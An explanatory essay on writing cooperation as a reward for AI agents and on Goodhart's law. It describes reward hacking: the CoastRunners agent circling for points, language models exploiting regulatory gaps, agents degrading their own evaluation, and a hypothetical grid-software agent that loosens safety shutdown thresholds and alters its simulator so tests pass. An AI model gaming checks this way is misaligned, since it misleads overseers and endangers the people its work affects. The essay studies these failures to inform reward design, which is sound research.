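# Writing cooperation as a reward function for AI agents, and whether it survives Goodhart's law

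## Rewards, equilibria and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Researchers have tried to combine the two by taking an outcome considered cooperative in game theory or welfare economics and turning it into a number for an agent to maximise. Some of these numbers are sums of everyone's gains, while others come from bargaining theory, the design of taxes, or attempts to measure what people are able to do for themselves. All of them raise the worry known as Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once someone makes it a target.

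A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. The agent learns by changing its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to make its total reward over time as large as possible. The *true objective* is what the designers want. Usually nobody can write it down, so the agent trains on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) recommends thinking of reward functions for complex real-world tasks as proxies rather than definitions of the goal. A proxy's scores can differ from the true objective's as long as both rank the agent's outputs in the same order. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve that order. How much a wrong ranking matters depends on *optimisation pressure*, how far training or search moves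 the agent towards higher proxy scores.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which translates between the concepts of game theory and reinforcement learning, uses the same numbers.

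| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 (sum 6) | 0, 5 (sum 5) |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 (sum 5) | 1, 1 (sum 2) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gives a reward of 5 and cooperating gives 3. If the other player defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defecting is better either way, so a player doesn't have to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant.

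A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their reward from 3 to 5 by defecting.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the textbook case of a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player's private incentive leads to an outcome worse for all. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define this precisely by three conditions: cooperating raises the group's welfare whatever the others do, each player does better by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.

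The first of those conditions depends on a *welfare function*, a formula that combines several parties' payoffs into one number. Willis and colleagues use the sum, which is a natural choice. One could instead follow the philosopher John Rawls and use the lowest payoff, which here is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when one player exploits the other. By that measure, cooperating with a defector lowers welfare from 1 to 0, so the game no longer meets the definition. Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma in this strict sense therefore depends on the choice of welfare function.

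### From an equilibrium to a reward

None of this yet gives an engineer a reward function to train an agent on. A Nash equilibrium is a property of all the players' strategies together, while a reward function scores the conduct of one agent. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference by fixing one player's move. If the second player cooperates, the first faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second player defects, those payoffs are 0 and 1. Defecting is the better choice in both cases, which is why the Prisoner's Dilemma is so easy to analyse.

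Most games are harder to reduce to a single-agent problem. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 1 if the partner hunts hare, while hunting hare pays 3 either way. "Play your part in the good equilibrium" therefore has no fixed meaning for one agent until the partner's policy is fixed. The reduction is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed, but it breaks down when they learn at the same time, because their policies keep changing.

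Rewarding the agents for reaching any equilibrium also would not help. The only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a total payoff of 2, although a total of 6 is possible. Translating cooperation into a reward function therefore requires changing the payoffs.

The simplest way to write cooperation as a reward is to give each player the sum of both payoffs. Each player then gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a mixed outcome and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating now gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, so it dominates, and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also a *cooperative equilibrium*, meaning an equilibrium whose outcome is better for all players than mutual defection. The outcome is better in the original payoffs too.

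The trick also works with more than two players. Willis and colleagues let each of *n* players keep a share *s* of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. When *s* = 1/*n*, every player receives the average of all the rewards, so an agent that maximises what it receives also maximises the group's total. Cooperation then becomes dominant in any game that meets their definition with the sum of rewards as the welfare function.

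Partial sharing is often enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, a player who keeps a share *s* gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 5*s* from exploiting a cooperator, so cooperating with a cooperator is better when *s* is below three fifths. Against a defector, cooperating is better when *s* is below four fifths. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask what multiple of the total payoff must be added to each player's own before the best joint outcome is an equilibrium. For this game the multiple is the deviator's gain divided by the group's loss, (5 − 3)/(6 − 5) = 2. This matches the three-fifths threshold, because adding twice the total to a player's own payoff weights self and other three to two. In some games, no finite multiple is enough. One example is Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, in which users overdraw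 a shared resource, although rewarding each user with the total alone would still make the best outcome an equilibrium.

Cooperation can formally be written as a reward, and in this game that only requires adding the players' payoffs together. Garrido-Merchán cautions, rightly it seems, that the Prisoner's Dilemma with summed payoffs is a different game, and that anyone who trains on it should report a change to the problem rather than a faster way of solving it. This hardly matters to an engineer who owns both agents, but it matters a great deal when the agents have separate owners, because each owner would have to accept the new payoffs. To get that acceptance, Willis and colleagues assume that the players can make binding agreements and that they all value a common currency equally.

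### What the sum takes for granted

The result also holds only if the payoffs are known and correctly measured. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) defines a social dilemma partly by the condition that twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeds the temptation payoff plus the exploited player's payoff. Here 6 exceeds 5, so the condition holds. But if a faulty instrument records the defector's gain as 7 instead of 5, the measured sum when only one player defects rises to 7, while the sum for mutual cooperation stays at 6. Agents that train on the sum will then learn to have one exploit the other, even though the reward formula hasn't changed.

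The choice of units causes a similar problem. Multiplying all of the first player's payoffs by ten doesn't change the original game, because that player still ranks the choices the same way and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. But the sum of payoffs is now higher when the first player exploits the second (50) than when both cooperate (33). Adding payoffs requires deciding how much one party's gain is worth relative to another's, and game theory alone doesn't determine that.

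Someone also has to measure the payoffs. In theory they are given, but a deployed system gets them from a sensor, a questionnaire, a company's accounts or another program's report, and whoever supplies the figures may have a stake in them.

The effect of a cooperative reward also depends on who counts as a player. Two shops whose pricing programs each earn more by undercutting the other are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reward equal to their joint profit would resolve it by teaching both programs to keep prices high. But this reward leaves out the customers, who benefit when the shops undercut each other.

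The sum doesn't always single out one outcome either. In the Stag Hunt above, it gives 8 for two stag hunters, 6 for two hare hunters and 4 for a mismatch, so both conventions are still equilibria and the designer still has to specify which one they want.

Finally, the other player may not share the reward. When an agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs plays one that maximises its own payoff, the second always defects. The first gets a reward of 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it cooperates every time, taking 0 in the original payoffs while its opponent takes 5. The agent is performing perfectly by its own reward function, but its owner might not want this result, and anyone who knows how it was built has good reason to defect against it.

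### Goodhart's law

Each of these gaps is between a measured quantity and what the designers cared about, and training optimizes the measured quantity. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular wording is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers per line of code. Paying programmers this way makes the number of lines a worse guide to their productivity.

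A standard example in reinforcement learning is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

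That is *reward hacking*, which means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true objective. DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that designers add to make a task easier to learn, and pointed out that this one had changed which policy was best. More training would not have sent the boat to the finish line, because circling earned a higher score than the agent could have earned by completing the course normally. The language models in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) similarly learned to exploit gaps in regulations because doing so raised their reward.

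In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. These failures often occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ.

The *regressional* variant arises from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, picking the highest proxy value also tends to pick a large error, so the chosen option will on average be worse than it looks. For example, if a thousand policies each play a few test games and we choose the one with the highest joint payoff, part of its lead will be luck in which partners it drew. This happens with any imperfect measure, though it can be fairly harmless. Arbital credits Garrabrant with the observation that when proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best way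 to get a high value of the goal. Noise is more dangerous when it is larger for some options than for others. If five actions are worth 10 each, with estimates that typically err by 2, and five are worth −20 each, with estimates that typically err by 100, the action with the highest estimate will probably be one of the bad ones.

In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the system out of that range. The proxy can then fail because the designers fitted too simple a formula to the cases they had seen, or because the relationship itself changes past a threshold, as when wind gauges under-read in winds stronger than their makers designed them for. Among ordinary negotiators, a high rate of agreement may well go with good deals, but an agent that maximises the rate will accept every offer, including ruinous ones. The boat race is probably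 another example, since the score was a decent guide to racing for players who were trying to race. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives another probable example, in which "maximize test coverage" produces software tests that run the lines of a program without checking its logic.

*Causal* failures come from acting on the proxy directly. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. Teams that cooperate well may send each other many messages, but rewarding agents for messages sent will produce more messages whether or not they cooperate better. Unlike the first two variants, this one does not require a mistake about how the proxy and goal were related beforehand. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the intervention itself breaks the link.

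The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law (using a social indicator to make decisions invites people to corrupt it) and with the possibly legendary story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. If an agent's reward rises with the gains its partners report, a partner can attract the agent's help by exaggerating the value of that help.

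For rewards meant to produce cooperation, this last variant deserves the most attention. Unlike a racing game, where no one profits from a badly designed score, a social dilemma always contains other players, who may well be optimising too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes agents that game a fixed evaluation system from agents that put effort into making the evaluation itself less accurate, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. The second kind is more worrying because, while better measurement improves the outcome against the first, these agents make the measurement worse as they act. The paper offers this part of its argument as conjecture.

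How much damage any of these failures does depends on how strongly the agent optimises the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues interpret Goodhart's law as predicting that optimising an imperfect proxy can improve the true objective up to some critical point, after which further optimisation makes things worse. Whether a given proxy has such a point is partly a mathematical question, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that very few proxies are safe against every policy an agent might adopt.

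## When a proxy survives optimisation

Training moves an agent from one policy to another, usually towards higher proxy scores. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a move can lower the true score. They call a proxy *hackable* if the agent has two policies available such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true objective. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one. (The paper also appeared under the title *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.)

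"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner gets twice as much from the second plan. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only options for each room are to always clean it or never clean it. It becomes hackable if the robot can also decide at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, on a random half of days, then scores an average of 0.5 a day on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner.

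### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Randomised policies cause this trouble in general, and the reason is geometric. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records, for every state *s* and action *a*, how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less:

*F*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ × (1 if the agent takes *a* in *s* at step *t*, otherwise 0)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a policy that cooperates in every round of an endless game has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for cooperating. The policy's expected total reward *J* is the reward for each action multiplied by its occupancy, added up:

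*J* = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*)

This makes the total reward linear in the occupancies. If one policy's occupancies lie halfway between those of two others, its total reward lies halfway between theirs for any reward function.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further along it earn more. When the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, the points fill a solid region. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step within that region goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. The two rewards then rank the policies at either end of the step in opposite orders.

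A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two rank all policies identically, in which case Skalse and colleagues call them *equivalent*, or if one is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same total. Their main theorem is that no other pair is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how strong this is. Suppose one program controls both players and the true objective is their joint payoff, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 for mutual defection. A proxy that records these as 6, 3 and 2 still puts the outcomes in the right order. But a policy that produces mutual cooperation half the time and mutual defection otherwise averages 4 on both scales, while a policy that always produces exploitation gets 3 on the proxy and 5 on the true objective. The proxy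 therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order. When the agent can choose between gambles, the proxy has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes right, as well as their order.

Considering only the policies that a competent learner would end up with doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score still contains a solid region, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

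Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. For any reward function, and any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancies, some proxy is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward towards one that would reverse the order of some pair of policies. The two policies must tie before their order can reverse, and the reward at which they tie is the proxy. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, which is why the robot could safely ignore the kitchen until it began to act at random. Even so, there may be little room to simplify the reward. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and any reward that gives three of them the same score also gives it to the fourth.

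Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only offending policy scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective, and training is unlikely to find such a policy. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which probably won't solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy could fail, but the theorem doesn't establish how often it will.

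*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts for its own proofs. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a trusted reference policy, and hacking means that the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy did. Correlation alone doesn't prevent that. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator with three possible outputs:

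| Output | Share of ordinary output | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over the generator's ordinary output, the correlation between acceptability and reward is about 0.88. But the third output earns the highest reward, and training the generator to produce only that output would lower its average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4. Such examples show that a designer has to check the proxy on the behaviour that optimisation will produce, even when the correlation on past behaviour is high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they don't show that every proxy turns harmful.

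### Leaving out something of value

The geometric argument shows that a bad step exists, but we need a further assumption, such as scarcity, to show that an optimiser will take it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but all of them draw on the same limited resources.

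A robot that maximises such a proxy drives every attribute the proxy omits to its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The value of the world is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either costs twice as much as the one before. Happiness is easy to measure and beauty isn't, so the proxy is *x* alone. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, worth 6.64. Suppose the world starts at 3 and 3, and the optimiser wastes nothing on the way:

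| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises throughout, but it works well only at first, while the optimiser is using spare resources. After that, the optimiser has to take from beauty, and by the end it gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness.

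Neth notes that the attributes can also stand for the well-being of different people, which makes the result relevant to cooperative rewards. If an agent fully optimises a reward that adds up only some parties' payoffs, it will push the omitted parties to the lowest level available wherever their interests compete with those of the included parties. The customers of the two shops with a joint-profit reward are in that position. Neth also compares the proxy to a bargain struck by only some of the people it affects.

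Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm from optimising a proxy that omits some attributes can exceed any limit under two conditions. The first is that changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible with the available resources or worse than any given level. This typically holds when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the designers reward, the sum of all four eventually drops below its starting point.

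Neth thinks the first condition is too weak because it leaves open whether the attributes can fall that far. If the example above starts with both attributes at 2, worth 4, the same optimisation ends at 4.25, a small improvement, because beauty cannot go below zero. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, even though proxies fail just as readily when value has one. Neth replaces it with Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy leaves the world worse off than doing nothing.

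This condition is better, though it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The conclusion still rests mostly on the exchange argument, which requires the attributes to compete. If honesty between two partners makes their joint output easier to produce, an agent rewarded only for output has no reason to remove that honesty. The results also concern the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins.

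Neth concludes that anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a function faces a dilemma, because a function broad enough to capture what matters is too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to write down will fail when optimised hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a way out in which the person keeps changing the proxy to cover whichever attributes currently matter most and least, while the robot holds all the others constant. Under their assumptions, this converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute, when the difficulty of measuring them was the reason for using a proxy. The objection seems right as applied to the guarantee of convergence, but occasional revision with imperfect information could still avoid a good deal of harm.

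### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy can also cover everything of value but measure it with error. The proxy score is then *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. How much of a high score is true value and how much is error depends on how quickly very large *V* and very large *X* become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential decay as that size increases. Power laws are heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

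Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and we pick an option that scores 10. If the error is also standard normal, the most likely explanation is a value of 5 and an error of 5, because two moderately rare events are far more probable together than one extreme event. Selection has therefore found a good option. If the error instead follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*³, an error above 10 has a probability of one in a thousand, while a true value above 10 has a probability of about one in 10²³. Almost every option that scores 10 will then have a huge error and an unremarkable true value.

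*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general versions, both of which assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the average for all options as the threshold for *U* rises. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, the expected true value grows without limit, provided that the true value itself has no upper limit.

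El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when that correlation goes to zero and *strong* when it turns negative. Suppose each candidate's score is a goal value between 0 and 1 plus a power-law error, and that errors above any large threshold average a third more than the threshold. If only candidates scoring at least 10 are kept, a candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 12, so its average score is 13. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its average score is 13.3. The correlation is negative among the candidates kept because the worse ones tend to score higher.

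Exponential errors are the boundary case, where further selection past a certain point neither helps nor hurts, because the expected excess over the threshold is the same however large an error a candidate needs to pass it. If the goal and the error both follow power laws but the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers goes to 1, so even a heavy-tailed error is tolerable.

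El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when the error may have a thick tail. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is pessimistic in many cases. For normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows selection down to about one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation fades. In one of their power-law examples, problems begin at around one in four million, whereas the rule of thumb sets the limit at one in 256.

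The worst results come from errors that depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is most negative. Stronger selection then makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. Selection can also fail when such errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come from these mediocre options when their errors are large and positive, so the expected true value ends up no higher than 1, however strong the selection.

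To test which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are programs trained on the judgements of people or other AI models to score text. They fed the models random strings of tokens and text from a chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, and a deliberate search for extreme inputs found only modestly higher scores. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality.

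A cooperative reward built from the players' own reports is probably less able to survive optimisation than a reward model. A player can exaggerate by any amount, and may have most reason to do so when its real gains are small, which would violate both assumptions. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it also hides real differences beyond the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its rewards were capped.

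### Effort on what the evaluation misses

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot optimises only its proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, allows for an agent that has partly absorbed its designers' goals. It builds on a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones their employer can easily measure.

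An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work. Each quality has a true weight *w*, and the evaluation rewards the ones it measures with weight *r*. The agent behaves as if the weights were:

- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)*w* for an unmeasured quality

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent follows the evaluation instead of the true objective. Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest effective weight relative to their true weight, so they receive less effort than they should.

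Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation measures only the first, also with weight 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 on each. An agent with λ = 0.5 spends 80 on the measured quality and 20 on the other, which loses about 5 percent of the achievable value. With λ = 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is 23 percent. As λ approaches 1, the unmeasured quality goes to zero, as in the exchange argument.

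The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than the paper's claim that reward hacking is structurally inevitable. The loss is relative to an ideal division of effort. An untrained agent might do much worse than the trained one, so the theorem is not an argument against training. The theorem also requires λ to be above zero, because an agent that had fully absorbed the true objective would ignore the gaps in its evaluation.

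The remaining premise is that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does. The proof needs an evaluation that gives some qualities no weight, but the paper treats a single overall score as covering just one dimension. A single score may leave some qualities out, but it doesn't have to. The sum of two players' payoffs, for example, is a single number that gives both players their proper weight.

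The paper also argues that the problem worsens as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. This much follows from the assumptions. The paper then concludes that distortion must keep growing, on the grounds that it rises as coverage falls.

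Its earlier theorem doesn't establish this, and it can be false. If the evaluation measures nothing, all the effective weights are (1 − λ)*w*, which keeps them in the right proportions, so the distortion disappears. The table below extends the square-root example with λ = 0.5, assuming that every pair of tools interacts and that the designers can run five checks per tool.

| Tools | Qualities | Share measured | Loss if each measured quality keeps a reward weight of 1 | Loss if the total reward weight equals the total true weight |
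|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If each measured quality keeps the same reward weight, the evaluation eventually becomes too small a part of the whole to do much damage. If a shrinking set of measured qualities carries the same total weight, the paper's warning is justified. The second case seems closer to an agent that trains hard on a few test results, but the argument depends on this extra assumption.

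### How much a safe reward must specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a reward must contain to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

They define catastrophe by means of two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a policy chosen in ignorance of both the environment and the designer's preferences, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the result of optimising an arbitrary reward with full knowledge of the environment, which they expect to be far worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit a meaningless goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. The theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of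 information about the true reward that a proxy must carry to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

The number *p* is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about the outcome it can achieve most reliably. *D* measures how far the safety threshold is above the arbitrary-reward baseline, and grows as good outcomes become rarer.

In the proof, the designer has to plan for every contingency, because the agent will pursue the highest-ranked reachable outcome and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be reachable. If any given outcome is reachable only one time in a thousand, the proxy must in effect put a good outcome at the top of most of a thousand separate lists. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so information about one list doesn't help with the others, and the bits needed for each list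 add up.

Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and *p* equal to one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger figures. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software, they suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. In their hypothetical example, the agent is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

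The result's main weakness is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. People's preferences are highly structured, and a short rule such as "count both players' payoffs equally" determines the value of an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by letting outcomes within a cluster share a value, and argue that the bound may stay just as large if similar outcomes are also similarly hard to reach. But the clusters' values are still independent, so a general rule can't carry over from one cluster to another. The result is best read as a warning about objectives that no short rule describes, or whose rule depends on quantities nobody can measure.

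The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which its authors call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation will together do better than the ignorant policy, as long as the ignorant policies are not all equally good. This is why so much practical work goes into early stopping and other limits on the optimiser. A proxy that has to hold up without such limits needs the following properties:

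- Apart from ties, it ranks the policies that the agent can adopt in the same order as the true objective. If the agent can randomise freely, it must also get the relative sizes of the differences right.
- It gives roughly the right weight to every quality and every party that competes for the same resources.
- Its errors have lighter tails than the true value, and they don't become larger or more extreme where the true value is low.
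- It contains enough information to put good outcomes first among those that turn out to be reachable, or else its designers can correct it while the agent is running.

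## Adding concern for others to each agent's reward

Giving every agent the sum of all payoffs makes cooperation dominant in theory, but agents often learn badly from it. If seven agents share one team reward, most of each agent's reward comes from the actions of the other six, and an agent can collect it while doing nothing. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. A common alternative keeps each agent's own payoff in its reward and adds a term for the other agents' payoffs, or for what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The designer then has to choose the added term's weight. Agents keep defecting if the weight is too low, and others can exploit them if it is too high.

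### Penalising unequal payoffs

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike inequality. Player *i*, one of *N* players with payoffs *r*, has the utility

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The weight α penalises having less than others, and β penalises having more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, treat the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

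In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, only exploitation produces inequality, so only those two outcomes change:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −5α |
| **Agent defects** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

A guilt weight of 0.4 lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 3. At that weight or higher, cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator. Against a defector, defecting still gives 1 and cooperating gives at most 0, whatever the weights. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt, so the penalty makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The agent also has some protection from exploitation, because it will defect if it expects its partner to defect.

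The formula penalizes differences in payoff, and an agent can shrink a difference by lowering the higher payoff. Suppose it can choose between an outcome that gives it 4 and its partner 6, and one that is worse for both, giving each of them 3. With an envy weight of α, the agent's utility is 4 − 2α for the first and 3 for the second, so it prefers the second if α is above 0.5. If the designers wanted the players to do well and used equality as a stand-in, this choice is reward hacking. Similarly, if the guilt weight is above 1, an agent that is ahead of its partner gains by throwing away some of its own payoff.

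Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind tested the formula on groups of five learning agents in two video games. The agents collected apples worth 1 each and could fine one another. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a water source away from the field, and clearing waste earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. Because agents collect apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total.

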